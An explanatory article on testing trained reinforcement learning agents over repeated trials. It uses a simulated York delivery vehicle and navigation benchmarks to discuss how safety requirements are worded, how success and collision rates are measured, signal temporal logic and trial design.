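# Testing a trained reinforcement learning agent over repeated trials: success, collisions, time in unsafe zones and safety requirements

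## The agent, the trial and an example vehicle

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Researchers have used the method to play Go and StarCraft and to control robots, and they have proposed it for driving and for managing energy systems. Before such an agent steers a real vehicle, testers need to find out how often it succeeds and how often it causes harm. A common way is to stop the learning, run the agent many times from varied starting positions, usually in a simulator, and record for each run whether it reached its goal, whether it hit anything, and how long it stayed in places it should avoid. These numbers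 are fairly easy to collect, but it is harder to determine when they justify claiming that the agent meets a safety requirement.

A state is the whole situation at one moment. For a vehicle in a yard, it includes the positions of the vehicle, its destination and everything it could run into. An action is what the agent does next, such as setting the speed of each wheel. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Formally, a policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over the possible actions, though some policies always pick the same action in the same state. In much current work the policy is a neural network, and it is hard to predict from the network's weights how the agent will behave in a particular situation. This is a large part of why people test agents by running them. A trial (many papers write "episode" or "rollout") is one run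 of the policy from a start state until an end condition, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards over that run.

To test a trained agent, engineers freeze its policy. They stop all updates, and normally exploration as well, so that every trial uses the same policy and the results can be pooled into one success rate. The end of the total reward curve from training is a poor substitute for this test, because the policy changes throughout training and the agent also tries actions that it does not yet rate highly, to discover better ones. The success rate applies only to the policy tested. A second training run of the same algorithm, from another random seed, gives a different policy that needs its own trials.

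### Reward and cost

Freezing the policy does not make total reward a good measure of safety. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a simulated delivery vehicle, developed at the University of York, whose reward shows the problem. At each step the vehicle earns an amount proportional to the distance it has gained on its goal. It loses 0.1 for a step inside an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting an obstacle. (The printed formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which taken literally would pay the vehicle for crashing; the text makes clear that they are deductions.) When one adds up a whole trial, the progress terms cancel except for the first and last distances:

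$$\text{total reward} = \beta\,(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}}) - 0.1\,n - 10\,k$$

In this sum, β is a constant, D is the distance to the goal, n is the number of steps in unsafe zones, and k is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose β is 1 and the goal lies 3 units away. A vehicle that reaches the goal after 25 steps in unsafe zones scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. A vehicle that avoids every zone but runs out of energy 2.5 units short of the goal also scores 0.5. Separate requirements to arrive and to limit time in unsafe zones would distinguish the first vehicle, which delivered its goods but may have damaged them, from the second, which did no harm but delivered nothing. The formula also makes one collision equivalent to 100 steps in an unsafe zone, which is not in any of the vehicle's requirements. It has no term for energy, so a late arrival earns the same as a prompt one.

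The standard remedy is to record harm separately from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI made the case for this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that a designer who includes safety in the reward has to guess the size of the penalty, because there is no way to check before training which penalty will give the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving can be the better strategy.

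Ray and colleagues therefore gave each of their simulated tasks two outputs per step. The reward measures progress on the task. The cost is by default 1 if the agent has just done something unsafe and 0 if it has not. The designer picks a budget d for the total cost of a trial, and the learning problem becomes

$$\text{maximise average total reward, subject to average total cost} \le d.$$

Ray and colleagues credit the theory of such constrained problems to Altman's 1999 work. They contributed a shared set of tasks, Safety Gym, and a way to score agents on it. They measured the average total reward, the average total cost, and the cost per step over the whole of training. The last measure reflects harm done while the agent is still learning. They ranked any agent that exceeded the cost limit below every agent that stayed within it, regardless of reward.

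One objection is that somebody still has to define the costs, and a careless definition leaves the agent just as unsafe as a careless reward would. Ray and colleagues responded that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that a rule such as not striking people should carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. The objection still applies to testing, because a count of unsafe steps includes only those that somebody thought to define as unsafe.

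Results from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, show that reward can be a poor guide to cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, trained a simulated car to drive to a series of goals with a cost budget of 25. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which ignores cost, earned the highest reward of the nine algorithms they compared, 32.57, with an average cost of 58.91. PPO-Lag, a version that adjusts the penalty during training until the agent keeps to the budget, earned 14.57 with a cost of 9.84. CPPO-PID earned only 1.00 with a cost of 61.71. The agents with the highest and lowest rewards therefore had similar costs, both more than twice the budget. The averages come from ten evaluation rounds, too few to separate algorithms with similar results, but these gaps are large.

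Subtracting cost from reward during training, as the York team did, can still produce a safe agent but doesn't guarantee one. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. They report that the agents stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and two at the hardest.

### Navigation tasks

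The car experiment uses a standard task called Goal, in which a robot moves on a flat floor towards a marked circle. The floor also has hazards, which are circular areas that the robot can drive through but should not. Some versions add solid objects: vases, which are small blocks that the robot can knock out of place, and pillars, which do not move. The robot senses its surroundings through simulated range sensors. The software draws a new random layout at the start of each trial, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one route. In the benchmark version, a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one, and the trial continues until time runs out.

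Time in hazards and contact with solid objects are different kinds of harm. A robot can cross a hazard for a few steps, incur a small penalty and carry on, often saving time. Tomilin and colleagues plotted the paths of two agents over one trial each of such a task. The agent that ignored the penalty drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The other, trained to keep the penalty within a limit, drove around most of the hazards and reached 31, so counting only goals would show almost no difference between the two.

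As of June 2026, Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in continuous control, where agents set speeds or forces instead of picking from a short list of moves. It returns reward and cost as separate numbers at every step. Their own benchmark, CRAX, runs similar tasks on graphics processors, which makes large numbers of trials practical, and they score each final policy over 128 trials. Other benchmarks include Safe-Control-Gym for control problems, HASARD for agents that see through a camera in a first-person game, and SafeOR-Gym for industrial planning.

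### The York vehicle

Imrie and colleagues built their vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium as a worked example for AMLAS-RL, their procedure for putting together a safety argument about a reinforcement learning component. The set-up resembles the first constrained level of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, which has eight hazards and one vase, according to the *Goal* documentation.

The vehicle has two wheels, and at each step the policy sets a speed between −1 and 1 for each wheel. The policy receives readings from 48 range sensors, with 16 spaced evenly in a circle for each of three targets: the goal, unsafe zones and obstacles. There are eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The zones stand for any area that might harm the goods on board, for example through radiation or magnetism, and the vehicle counts as inside one when it is less than 0.2 from the centre. Hitting the obstacle ends the mission in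 failure. The software places the vehicle, the goal, the zones and the obstacle at random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one unit per step whatever it does, so it has 250 steps to reach the goal.

The team set three safety requirements before training. The 60% figure in the first comes from knowledge of the application. The 20-step figure in the second comes from a hazard study, which found that a total of around 20 or more steps in unsafe zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. The third reflects the danger to people who would have to retrieve a damaged vehicle.

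- SR1: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: the vehicle is not in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps.
- SR3: the vehicle does not collide with the obstacle, with a stated probability of 0.1, which the team's later checks treat as an upper limit on the chance of a collision.

SR2 and SR3 both leave room for more than one reading.

The developers trained the policy for 500 episodes with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates how good they are. They let each training episode last up to 500 steps, twice what the energy supply allows, so that the vehicle would explore. A success after step 250 would therefore have been a failure under SR1, which is another reason not to rely on the training curve as a test.

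Two teams then tested the frozen policy. The developers ran 1,000 internal trials with random layouts, each ending when the vehicle reached the goal, collided or ran out of energy. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, ran 500 general trials, also with random layouts, and 250 targeted trials in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model of the vehicle's behaviour, and used an automated method called model checking to calculate the same three quantities from that model.

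| Test | Trials | Reached goal with energy left | Mean steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 (to build the model) | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Successful missions in the internal trials ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so a typical success took about 89 steps. An internal trial can end only in success, a collision or an empty battery, so about 32% must have ended with an empty battery, several times the share that ended in a collision. The printed collision rate of 7.56% cannot be exact, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

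After the internal trials, Imrie and colleagues wrote that the results "indicate satisfaction" of the requirements, and the developers passed the policy on. Imrie and colleagues judged the verification results to be consistent overall with the vehicle meeting the requirements, except in the targeted trials, where they found that it failed SR1 and SR2. They advised going back to revise the training and test plans. In discussing deployment, they stated that the vehicle did not satisfy the requirements at verification.

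### Observed rates and true rates

The success rate was 60.2% in the internal trials and 60.8% in the general verification trials. Both sets used the same policy and, as far as the published description shows, the same conditions. They differed in the layouts drawn, so each batch had its own mix of easy and hard layouts.

The true success rate is the share of trials that would succeed if they continued forever under the same conditions. We can't observe it, but we can estimate it from a batch of trials. The estimate will usually be slightly off, and a larger batch tends to reduce the error. This error matters for SR1 because the internal result, 602 successes in 1,000 trials, is only just above the required 60%. If the vehicle's true rate were 59%, slightly below the requirement, a batch of 1,000 trials would still show 602 or more successes about 23% of the time.

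The targeted trials deliberately start the vehicle close to the obstacle, so their 57.6% estimates the true rate for those starts specifically. Chance and the harder starting positions may each account for part of the gap between 57.6% and 60.8%, but the two percentages alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

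## From a safety requirement to a measurable quantity

Comparing a success rate of 60.2% with a requirement of 60% makes sense only if the requirement specifies what counts as a success, which starting positions it covers, and how confident the testers must be in the result. A requirement that trials can test has five parts, and SR1 includes three of them.

| Part | In SR1 |
|---|---|
| Event or quantity in one trial | The vehicle is in the destination area with energy left |
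| Way of combining trials (probability, mean, quantile or maximum) | Probability |
| Threshold | At least 0.6 |
| Operating conditions | Absent from the wording |
| Confidence that the evidence must reach | Absent |

SR1 doesn't include the operating conditions, which Imrie and colleagues set elsewhere by giving every object a random position. In the targeted trials, the vehicle starts beside the obstacle and succeeds 57.6% of the time. That rate breaches SR1 if the requirement has to hold for each kind of start, but not if it covers random layouts as a whole, because easier starts can make up the difference. Imrie and colleagues took the stricter view when they wrote that the vehicle fails SR1 in that situation.

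The published plans give no confidence level and nothing that makes up for its absence. Under the internal test plan, the developers compare average outcomes with the requirements, so 60.2% passes and 59.9% fails, regardless of the number of trials.

### Three forms of requirement

The simplest form limits the probability of an event:

$$P(\text{event}) \le p$$

SR1 takes this form when stated in terms of failure: the vehicle may fail to arrive in at most 40% of missions. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many safety specifications in robotics naturally take this form, such as a limit on the chance of hitting an obstacle during a trial.

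Another form limits an average. Let C be the cost of one trial, for example the number of steps in unsafe zones, and let 𝔼 stand for the mean over all the trials the policy could produce:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

This is the limit that Ray and colleagues set in Safety Gym. A learning problem with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, made up of its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say the constrained version is popular because cost adds up over a trial just as reward does. A training algorithm can therefore combine the two into a single weighted sum. Probability limits are much harder to train for, and most of the work they surveyed relies on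 approximations or extra assumptions.

The third form limits the cost of individual trials:

$$P(C \le d) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.05, at least 95% of trials must stay within the budget, and with ε = 0, every trial must. This requirement limits the probability that a trial's cost exceeds d. Whoever writes it has to choose both d, the highest acceptable cost in one trial, and ε, which sets how often the agent may exceed d.

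Suppose an invented vehicle spends the following numbers of steps in unsafe zones over ten trials, and treat the ten as the complete record, so that sampling error plays no part:

0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 45, 60

The mean is 14.1, so the vehicle meets a limit of 20 on the mean. But two trials in ten exceed 20, so it fails a requirement that 90% of trials stay within 20 steps. If the last two values were 20 and 200, the vehicle would meet the 90% requirement but fail the limit on the mean. Nine trials in ten would stay within 20 steps, and the mean would be 25.6.

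The right form depends on how the harm arises. A limit on the mean suits harm that adds up across trials, such as tyre wear, but is poorly suited to harm that occurs once a single trial crosses some level. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car whose average consumption just equals the battery's capacity would satisfy a limit on the mean but still run out of charge on many trips.

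Training for the mean can produce this kind of spread. In a small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeatedly go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If every trial must stay within 5 units of damage, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right. If only the mean must stay within 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but under the random policy one trial in six does no damage and about one in three does more than 5 units.

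A high-confidence guarantee doesn't necessarily remove this problem. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy chosen during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. Individual trials can still exceed the budget, as the paper notes in its definition of safety.

In some cases, a mean is enough to show that a probability limit is met. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step in a trial can't be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A mean of 0.05 unsafe steps per trial therefore guarantees that at least 95% of trials have none. This bound is no help for the York vehicle's time in unsafe zones, because the internal mean is 15.94 and no probability exceeds 1. A collision ends the vehicle's mission, so each mission has either 0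 or 1 collisions, and the mean number of collisions equals the collision probability.

### The wording of SR2 and SR3

Under SR2, the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". The hazard study behind this limit refers to cumulative time, which suggests that the limit applies to the total over a mission. The wording could also mean a limit on each visit, which would allow any number of visits of up to 20 timesteps. SR2 allows no exceptions, so under the cumulative reading its literal form is P(C ≤ 20) = 1, where C is the total number of timesteps the vehicle spends in unsafe zones during one mission.

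Both teams reported the mean of C instead, and the model check also calculated an expected value. These results test the requirement 𝔼[C] ≤ 20, not the one the team wrote. The number of missions that went over 20 steps can't be determined from a mean of 15.94, and Imrie and colleagues do not report it. The targeted mean of 23.48 does show that at least one mission exceeded 20 steps, so the literal SR2 fails for starts near the obstacle. It also fails for random layouts if random placement can produce such starts, which seems likely because objects may occupy any free position.

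If a requirement allows no exceptions, a single violation shows that the agent fails it, but no finite number of missions without a violation can prove that the agent meets it. SR2 would be more usable if it set a minimum share of missions, for example that the total stays within 20 steps in at least 95% of them. The people who analysed the hazard should set that share, because it depends on how many damaged loads the operator can accept.

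SR3 is harder to interpret. It requires the vehicle to avoid hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1", which has at least four readings:

- The vehicle avoids a collision with probability 0.1. This is the most literal reading, and it would permit collisions in 90% of missions, so the team can't have meant it.
- A mission with a random layout has at most a 10% chance of a collision.
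- Whatever the layout, a mission has at most a 10% chance of a collision.
- Over all the missions the vehicle ever runs, there is at most a 10% chance that any collision occurs.

The verification team's check uses the limit for a mission with a random layout. The printed formula swaps the codes for collision and arrival, but the intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text. The observed rates from random layouts, 5.4% to 7.56%, are below that limit, though this comparison doesn't account for sampling error. Checking the limit for every layout would require testing the most difficult layouts, and the targeted trials cover only one kind of difficulty.

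If SR3 covers all missions together, the vehicle fails it by the second mission. With a collision rate of 5.4% per mission, and assuming missions are independent, the chance of at least one collision in two missions is 10.5%. Keeping that chance below 10% over 100 missions would require a collision rate of about 0.1% per mission.

### Signal temporal logic

Engineers can avoid many of these ambiguities by writing requirements in a formal language such as signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how measured values may change over time. A program can check an STL formula against the record of a trial. The basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.1". The operator F, for "eventually", requires a statement to be true at some step in an interval. The operator G, for "always", requires it to be true at every step in the interval, and ∧ means "and".

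For the York vehicle, let g be the distance to the centre of the goal, r the radius of the goal area, and o the distance to the obstacle, with a collision when o falls below 0.1. "Reach the goal within 250 steps and never touch the obstacle" becomes

$$F_{[0,250]}(g \le r)\ \wedge\ G_{[0,250]}(o \ge 0.1)$$

Writing the formula reveals details that are easy to miss in the sentence. SR1 requires energy above zero on arrival, and the battery is empty at step 250, so strictly the vehicle must arrive by step 249. "Never" could also include the time after arrival. The trials end on arrival and can't show the difference, but a real vehicle could deliver its goods and then hit the obstacle on its way out. If only the time before arrival matters, the formula can use the "until" operator to require that the vehicle keep clear of the obstacle until it reaches the goal.

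STL also gives each trial a robustness score, which measures how far the trial is from the boundary between satisfying the formula and violating it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard rules. An inequality scores the margin by which it holds, or a negative number if it fails. "Eventually" takes the largest score in the interval, "always" takes the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. The score for the York formula is therefore

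$$\rho = \min\Big\{\max_{t}\,(r - g_t),\ \ \min_{t}\,(o_t - 0.1)\Big\}$$

where t runs over the steps of the trial. A positive score means that the trial satisfied the formula, and a negative score that it violated it. If every recorded distance changed by less than the size of the score, the verdict would stay the same.

Suppose the vehicle reaches the goal after passing the obstacle at a distance of 0.12. The obstacle part scores 0.02, a near miss. The trial stops as soon as the vehicle crosses the edge of the goal area, so the goal part is also small, perhaps 0.01, and that becomes the whole trial's score. A vehicle that stayed half a metre clear of the obstacle would also score 0.01. Testers therefore need to score the two parts separately to find near misses.

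SR2 needs something that STL lacks. STL can require the vehicle to leave a zone within 20 steps of entering it, but it can't add up time over separate visits. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with an electrical standard that limits the total time in any one minute for which a voltage may exceed certain levels. They added an operator, written here as a bold **C**, that requires a statement to hold for at least a given number of steps. A limit on time inside the zones then becomes a minimum for time outside them:

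$$\mathbf{C}^{230}_{[0,249]}\,(u \ge 0.2)$$

Here u is the distance to the centre of the nearest zone. If the vehicle is outside for at least 230 of 250 steps, it is inside for at most 20. When a mission ends early, the remaining steps have to count as outside. The robustness score of this formula is the 230th largest of the 250 margins. Because the score is a distance, testers still need to count the steps inside to see how many steps over the limit a mission went.

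In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) used robustness scores to evaluate and retrain two agents, one driving in a Mario Kart game and one steering a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Regulators translate plain-language rules into STL and score 100 trials of the agent. The designers then adjust the reward, retrain the agent, and submit the new policy to the same evaluation. The table gives the results before and after retraining, with the driving rules first.

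| Rule | Trials satisfying it | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below the speed limit | 30% → 83% | −13 → 1,008 | −12 → −10 |
| Return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8% → 99% | −1,740 → 80 | −19 → −19 |
| Finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 86% → 100% | 86 → 100 | 0 → 1 |
| Stop turning sharply within 50 steps | 9% → 36% | −1.43 → −0.45 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −39.6 → −13.87 | −1.65 → −0.88 |
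| Move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | 2.05 → 10.09 | −0.23 → −0.23 |

After retraining, the agent satisfied each of the six rules in more trials, but for three of them the lowest score stayed the same, so the worst violation was as bad as before. Sanano and colleagues present the sum of scores as a measure of average performance, but it can mislead in the same way as a mean cost. Before retraining, the sum for the obstacle rule was positive even though the agent broke the rule in 55 of the 100 trials, because wide margins in some trials outweighed the violations in others.

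The track rule's totals fit exactly if every successful trial scored 1 and every failed trial scored −19 (8 − 92 × 19 = −1,740, and 99 − 19 = 80). If so, the score gives no information beyond the pass rate, probably because the rule uses a yes-or-no measurement of whether the car is on the track. All the driving trials used the same starting conditions and differed only through the policy's random choices, so the 99% pass rate applies to those conditions.

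A formula can also be incomplete. The printed obstacle rule gives the distance to which the robot must retreat only as "X". Even a complete formula may be hard for people to check. Experiments reported in *STL* (2023) suggest that people do not readily understand temporal logic specifications and that experts overestimate how readable they are, although Sanano and colleagues describe STL as readable by humans. It seems sensible to keep the plain sentence next to the formula and to test both on a few example trials whose correct verdicts everyone agrees on.

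### Where thresholds come from

The 20-step limit in SR2 came from a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team considers how each part of a system could deviate from its intended behaviour and what harm would follow. SR2 allows exactly 20 steps, so it leaves no margin below the level that worried the analysts. The limit also depends on the simulator's time step. If engineers halved it, 20 steps would represent half the exposure, so a limit in seconds would be safer to carry over to a real vehicle.

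The other thresholds are less well justified. Imrie and colleagues give no calculation for the 60% success rate, and they do not explain why the limit on the chance of collision is 10% rather than, say, 2%. Deriving the collision limit would require at least the number of missions, the chance of injury when someone retrieves a damaged vehicle, and the injury rate the operator will tolerate.

A budget from a benchmark has no such link to harm. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluates agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a budget of 25 and trials of up to 1,000 steps. In the four navigation tasks, cost counts violations such as entering a hazard. In the four locomotion tasks, it counts steps on which a simulated body moves faster than a set speed. Harm is very unlikely to become unacceptable at exactly 25 in both groups. A shared budget is useful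 for comparing algorithms, but an agent that meets it does not necessarily meet a safety requirement. For the York vehicle, a budget of 25 would allow five more steps than SR2 does. If the goods could withstand 200 steps in the zones, some vehicles that do no harm would fail to meet the budget.

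## Setting up the trials

The York vehicle's 60.2% success rate depends on how the test was set up. The same frozen policy would have produced a different rate in a larger yard or with more energy on board. Testers settle such details before the first trial, and some can change the result by far more than the 0.2 percentage points between the vehicle's success rate and the required rate.

### Start states, seeds and actions

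The distribution of start states determines how many easy and difficult trials a test contains. The York vehicle was trained on the same random mix of layouts used in the general tests. Starting the vehicle closer to its goal would raise the success rate, and the shorter trips would usually reduce collisions and time in unsafe zones. Adding obstacles or spreading the objects over a wider area would generally have the opposite effect.

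Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RoboLab*, using a simulated robot arm that puts objects into a bowl. (The policies learned from human demonstrations, but testers freeze and run them as they would a reinforcement learning agent.) The software moved the objects at random by up to 10, 20 or 30 cm from their usual places. The best policy succeeded in 95% of trials at 10 cm and 20 cm, but in only 62.5% at 30 cm. Another policy's success rate fell from 55% to 40% and then 35%. Success was most likely for objects about half a metre from the robot, probably because of its reach, so a test that puts most objects there would overstate how well all the policies perform.

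A random seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, and the same seed can reproduce the same sequence of layouts. Testers should keep a set of seeds that the developers never use in training. If the York developers had restarted the generator from the training seed, up to half of their 1,000 internal trials could have repeated the 500 training layouts. A policy tends to succeed more often and cause less harm on layouts it has practised on. New seeds are not enough if the layouts hardly vary. Yang and colleagues criticise popular robotics benchmarks for training and testing policies in nearly identical scenes, which makes a high success rate easy to reach.

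Testers also have to decide how the policy picks its actions. DDPG, which the York team used, produces a single action for each observation. PPO produces a probability distribution, so the agent can either sample an action from it or always take the most likely one. Sampling makes the agent's path less steady, which probably causes more collisions in tight spaces. But it can free an agent that would otherwise repeat a failing action until time runs out. It seems best to test whichever method the operator will use.

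### Time limits, endings and records

A longer time limit can raise but not lower the success rate, the collision rate per trial and the mean time in unsafe zones, provided the policy doesn't observe how much time is left. Trials that have finished don't change, and the others get more steps to arrive, crash or enter a zone. Under the 500-step limit from training, some of the York trials that ended with an empty battery would have become successes and others collisions, so the success rate could have been anywhere from 60.2% to about 92%. The late successes would still fail SR1, so the time limit in a test should come from that requirement.

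The success rate also depends on how arrival is defined. A stricter York test could require the vehicle to stop in the goal area, which would lower the rate by excluding runs in which it only drives through. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learning methods for robot hands, cites a system whose developers scored the same trials under two sets of thresholds and got success rates nearly twenty points apart.

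The data testers log limits which metrics they can compute afterwards. The York developers planned to record totals for each training episode: the reward, whether and when the vehicle arrived, any collisions and the time in zones. If SR2 limits each visit to a zone, testers need a log of every step, because a total of 25 steps in zones could mean one long visit or five short ones. The log should include the positions of all objects, the action, the distance to each hazard, any contact, and the energy left. Testers can then shorten the time limit or change a threshold without running the trials again, though they can't extend a trial that has ended. Logging 60 numbers per step over 1,000 trials of 250 steps takes only about 60 megabytes of storage.

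The log needs a separate entry for contact. Some navigation software infers a collision from the agent's failure to move. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, found that this method missed 78% to 88% of the trials in which the simulator registered contact, because the agents kept moving along the wall. A collision rate based on this method would be far too low.

### What happens after a collision

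A trial can end at the first collision or continue. Ending it suits the York vehicle, whose mission is over after a collision, but also leaves the vehicle less time to enter unsafe zones. If the trial continues, the success rate can rise because some agents recover and arrive, and the total number of collisions can rise because one agent may hit several things. The share of trials with at least one collision is the same under both rules, because they differ only after the first collision.

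If the trial continues after contact, the simulator also needs a rule for how the agent then moves. Pham and colleagues measured the effect of this rule in their VLN-SAFE benchmark. Its agents move through scanned buildings by following written directions, such as to go downstairs, turn left and stop by the kitchen table. A trial succeeds if the agent gives a stop command within 3 metres of the goal, and it fails if the agent has not stopped after 500 actions.

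The Habitat simulator keeps a map of the floor on which the agent can stand. When a forward step would end outside the map, Habitat either slides or blocks the agent, depending on the setting. Sliding, the common setting in this field, moves the agent to the nearest permitted point, so an agent that walks into a wall at an angle glides along it. Blocking leaves the agent roughly where it was. Pham and colleagues ran six published agents, all frozen, on the same 1,839 navigation tasks under each setting.

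| Agent | Success with sliding | Success with blocking | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | −36.1 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | −14.1 |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | −15.4 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | −28.3 |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | −18.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | −11.7 |

Success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 points when blocking replaced sliding, and the order of the agents changed. OmniNav was the best of the six with sliding but third with blocking. Pham and colleagues also ran two agents on a second set of 1,223 tasks with longer routes, where the falls were larger still, at 34.6 and 39.5 points. Success fell mainly because agents got stuck. The share of trials with a run of at least five forward steps that barely moved the agent was 4% to 6% with sliding and 43% to 71% with blocking. Of the papers in Pham and colleagues' survey that report standard results on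 such tasks, only three state which setting they used.

Neither setting reproduces a real collision. Contact in this benchmark means only that the map shortened a step, with no force or damage, whereas a real robot might scrape along a wall, stop or fall over. Pham and colleagues regard blocking as the more cautious choice for an agent meant for a robot. The choice doesn't arise for the York vehicle because its trials end on contact.

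### Paired trials

The comparison of sliding and blocking is a paired design. Each agent attempted the same tasks in the same order, with the same random seed, under both settings. An easy task is then easy in both runs, and differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. Only the tasks whose outcome changes contribute to the difference. If b tasks succeed only under the first condition, c succeed only under the second, and n is the number of tasks, the difference in success rate and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) are

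$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

In another paired comparison, Pham and colleagues ran the agents under blocking with and without a guard, an added program that vetoes risky forward steps. For ETP-R1, 173 tasks succeeded only with the guard and 46 only without it. The gain is 127 tasks in 1,839, or 6.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Two separate sets of 1,839 tasks would have given a standard error of about 1.6 points, and matching the paired precision would take more than four times as many tasks.

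Pham and colleagues used McNemar's exact test to check whether chance could explain a difference. If the setting had no effect, each task whose outcome changed would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In the comparison of sliding with blocking, that probability was below 10⁻⁵⁰ for every agent.

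The paired runs seem to have differed in more than what followed a collision. Of the tasks that an agent completed without contact under sliding, it failed between 11% and 42% under blocking, although an agent that touches nothing should behave identically under both settings. The simulator may have failed to register some slight contacts, or the agents' computations may have included some randomness. Randomness alone can't explain the large net falls in success, because it would turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures.

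### Repeated layouts and independence

Two trials on the same layout tend to have similar outcomes, which is useful for pairing but a drawback when testers want to estimate a single success rate. Two trials are independent if, once the true success rate is known, the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the other. Trials on separately drawn layouts are independent, but trials that repeat a layout generally aren't, because they share its difficulty.

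Suppose a test has n trials, made up of layouts that the testers repeat m times each. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials on the same layout. It is 0 if the layout makes no difference and 1 if the layout decides the outcome completely. The variance of the observed success rate is then larger than for independent trials by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the test is worth only

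$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For 100 layouts repeated 10 times each, with ρ = 0.5, this comes to 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. The standard error is 2.3 times what a tester would calculate from 1,000 independent trials.

A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding robot five times on each of five starting arrangements. One policy succeeded in all 15 trials on three of the arrangements. Its overall success rate was 72%, so it must have succeeded in only 3 of the 10 trials on the other two. The standard estimate of ρ from these counts is between 0.57 and 0.75, depending on how the three successes were divided. The estimate is rough because there were only five arrangements, but it would mean that the 25 trials give about as much information as six to eight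 independent trials.

If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, as the York vehicle's does, and the simulator has no randomness, then ρ is 1. Repeated trials on the same layout would be identical, so 1,000 trials on 100 layouts would give only as much information as 100 trials. The York team avoided this problem by drawing a new layout for each trial. This is nearly always the better way to estimate a success rate in simulation, where a new layout takes almost no effort to generate.

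Repeating a layout makes sense when testers want to know whether an agent with random actions fails there every time or only occasionally, or when setting up a new layout takes much longer than running a trial. The number of layouts still limits what they can conclude. Similarly, Abuelsamen argues that more trials with the same few objects can't support a claim that a robot hand can handle unfamiliar ones, and calculates that a margin of 10 points either way would take 93 objects.

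Events within one long trial can also depend on each other. If a robot reaches 33 goals in one trial of the Goal task, these are not 33 independent tests, because the robot sets out for each goal from where it reached the last one. Jobs in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, are also dependent, because each starts from the state the previous job left behind. The paper recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or correcting for the dependence, but warns that these corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

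### Trials on physical robots

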